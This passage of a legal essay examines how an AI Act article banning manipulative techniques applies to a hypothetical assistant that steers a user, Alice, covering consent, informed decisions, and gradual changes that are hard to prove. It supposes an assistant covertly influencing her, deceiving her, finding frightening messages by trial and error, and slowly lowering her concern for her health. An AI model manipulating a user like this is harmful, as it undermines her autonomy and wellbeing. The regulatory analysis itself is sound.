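- this causes significant harm to her or somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

The article contains no exception for people who requested the influence. If an assistant deceived Alice and ruined her health or emptied her savings, her signature alone would not exempt the company from the ban. The Act's preamble does allow lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment, that follow medical standards, and it gives explicit consent as an example of what those standards may require. That may matter for a therapist who uses AI, but it does not exempt an app just because its users click "I agree".

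Even if the assistant hides its methods, most steering toward a healthy dinner probably falls outside the ban, because the dinner does no significant harm. Complying with the article therefore doesn't show that Alice's consent was informed or that the assistant kept to her terms. The condition about decisions she would not otherwise have taken doesn't separate good steering from bad either, because any reminder or commitment device that works would meet it.

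The condition about informed decisions is less clear. Alice might make a well-informed decision in September to accept influence that she won't notice in October. The article doesn't specify whether she must be able to decide when she plans or when she acts, so a court could treat the September decision as the one that counts, or ask whether the assistant impaired her judgment in October. It is also debatable whether an assistant is using a "purposefully" manipulative technique if it discovers a frightening message by trial and error and nobody designed it to frighten people.

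Gradual change would be especially hard to address under the article. Lowering Alice's concern for her health by 2 points in a month may do no significant harm, and after a year she may deny that anyone has harmed her. An authority investigating the company would have to show that the assistant caused the change and that harm followed or was likely to. Its chances would be much better if her friend had kept the September page and her phone had kept the log.
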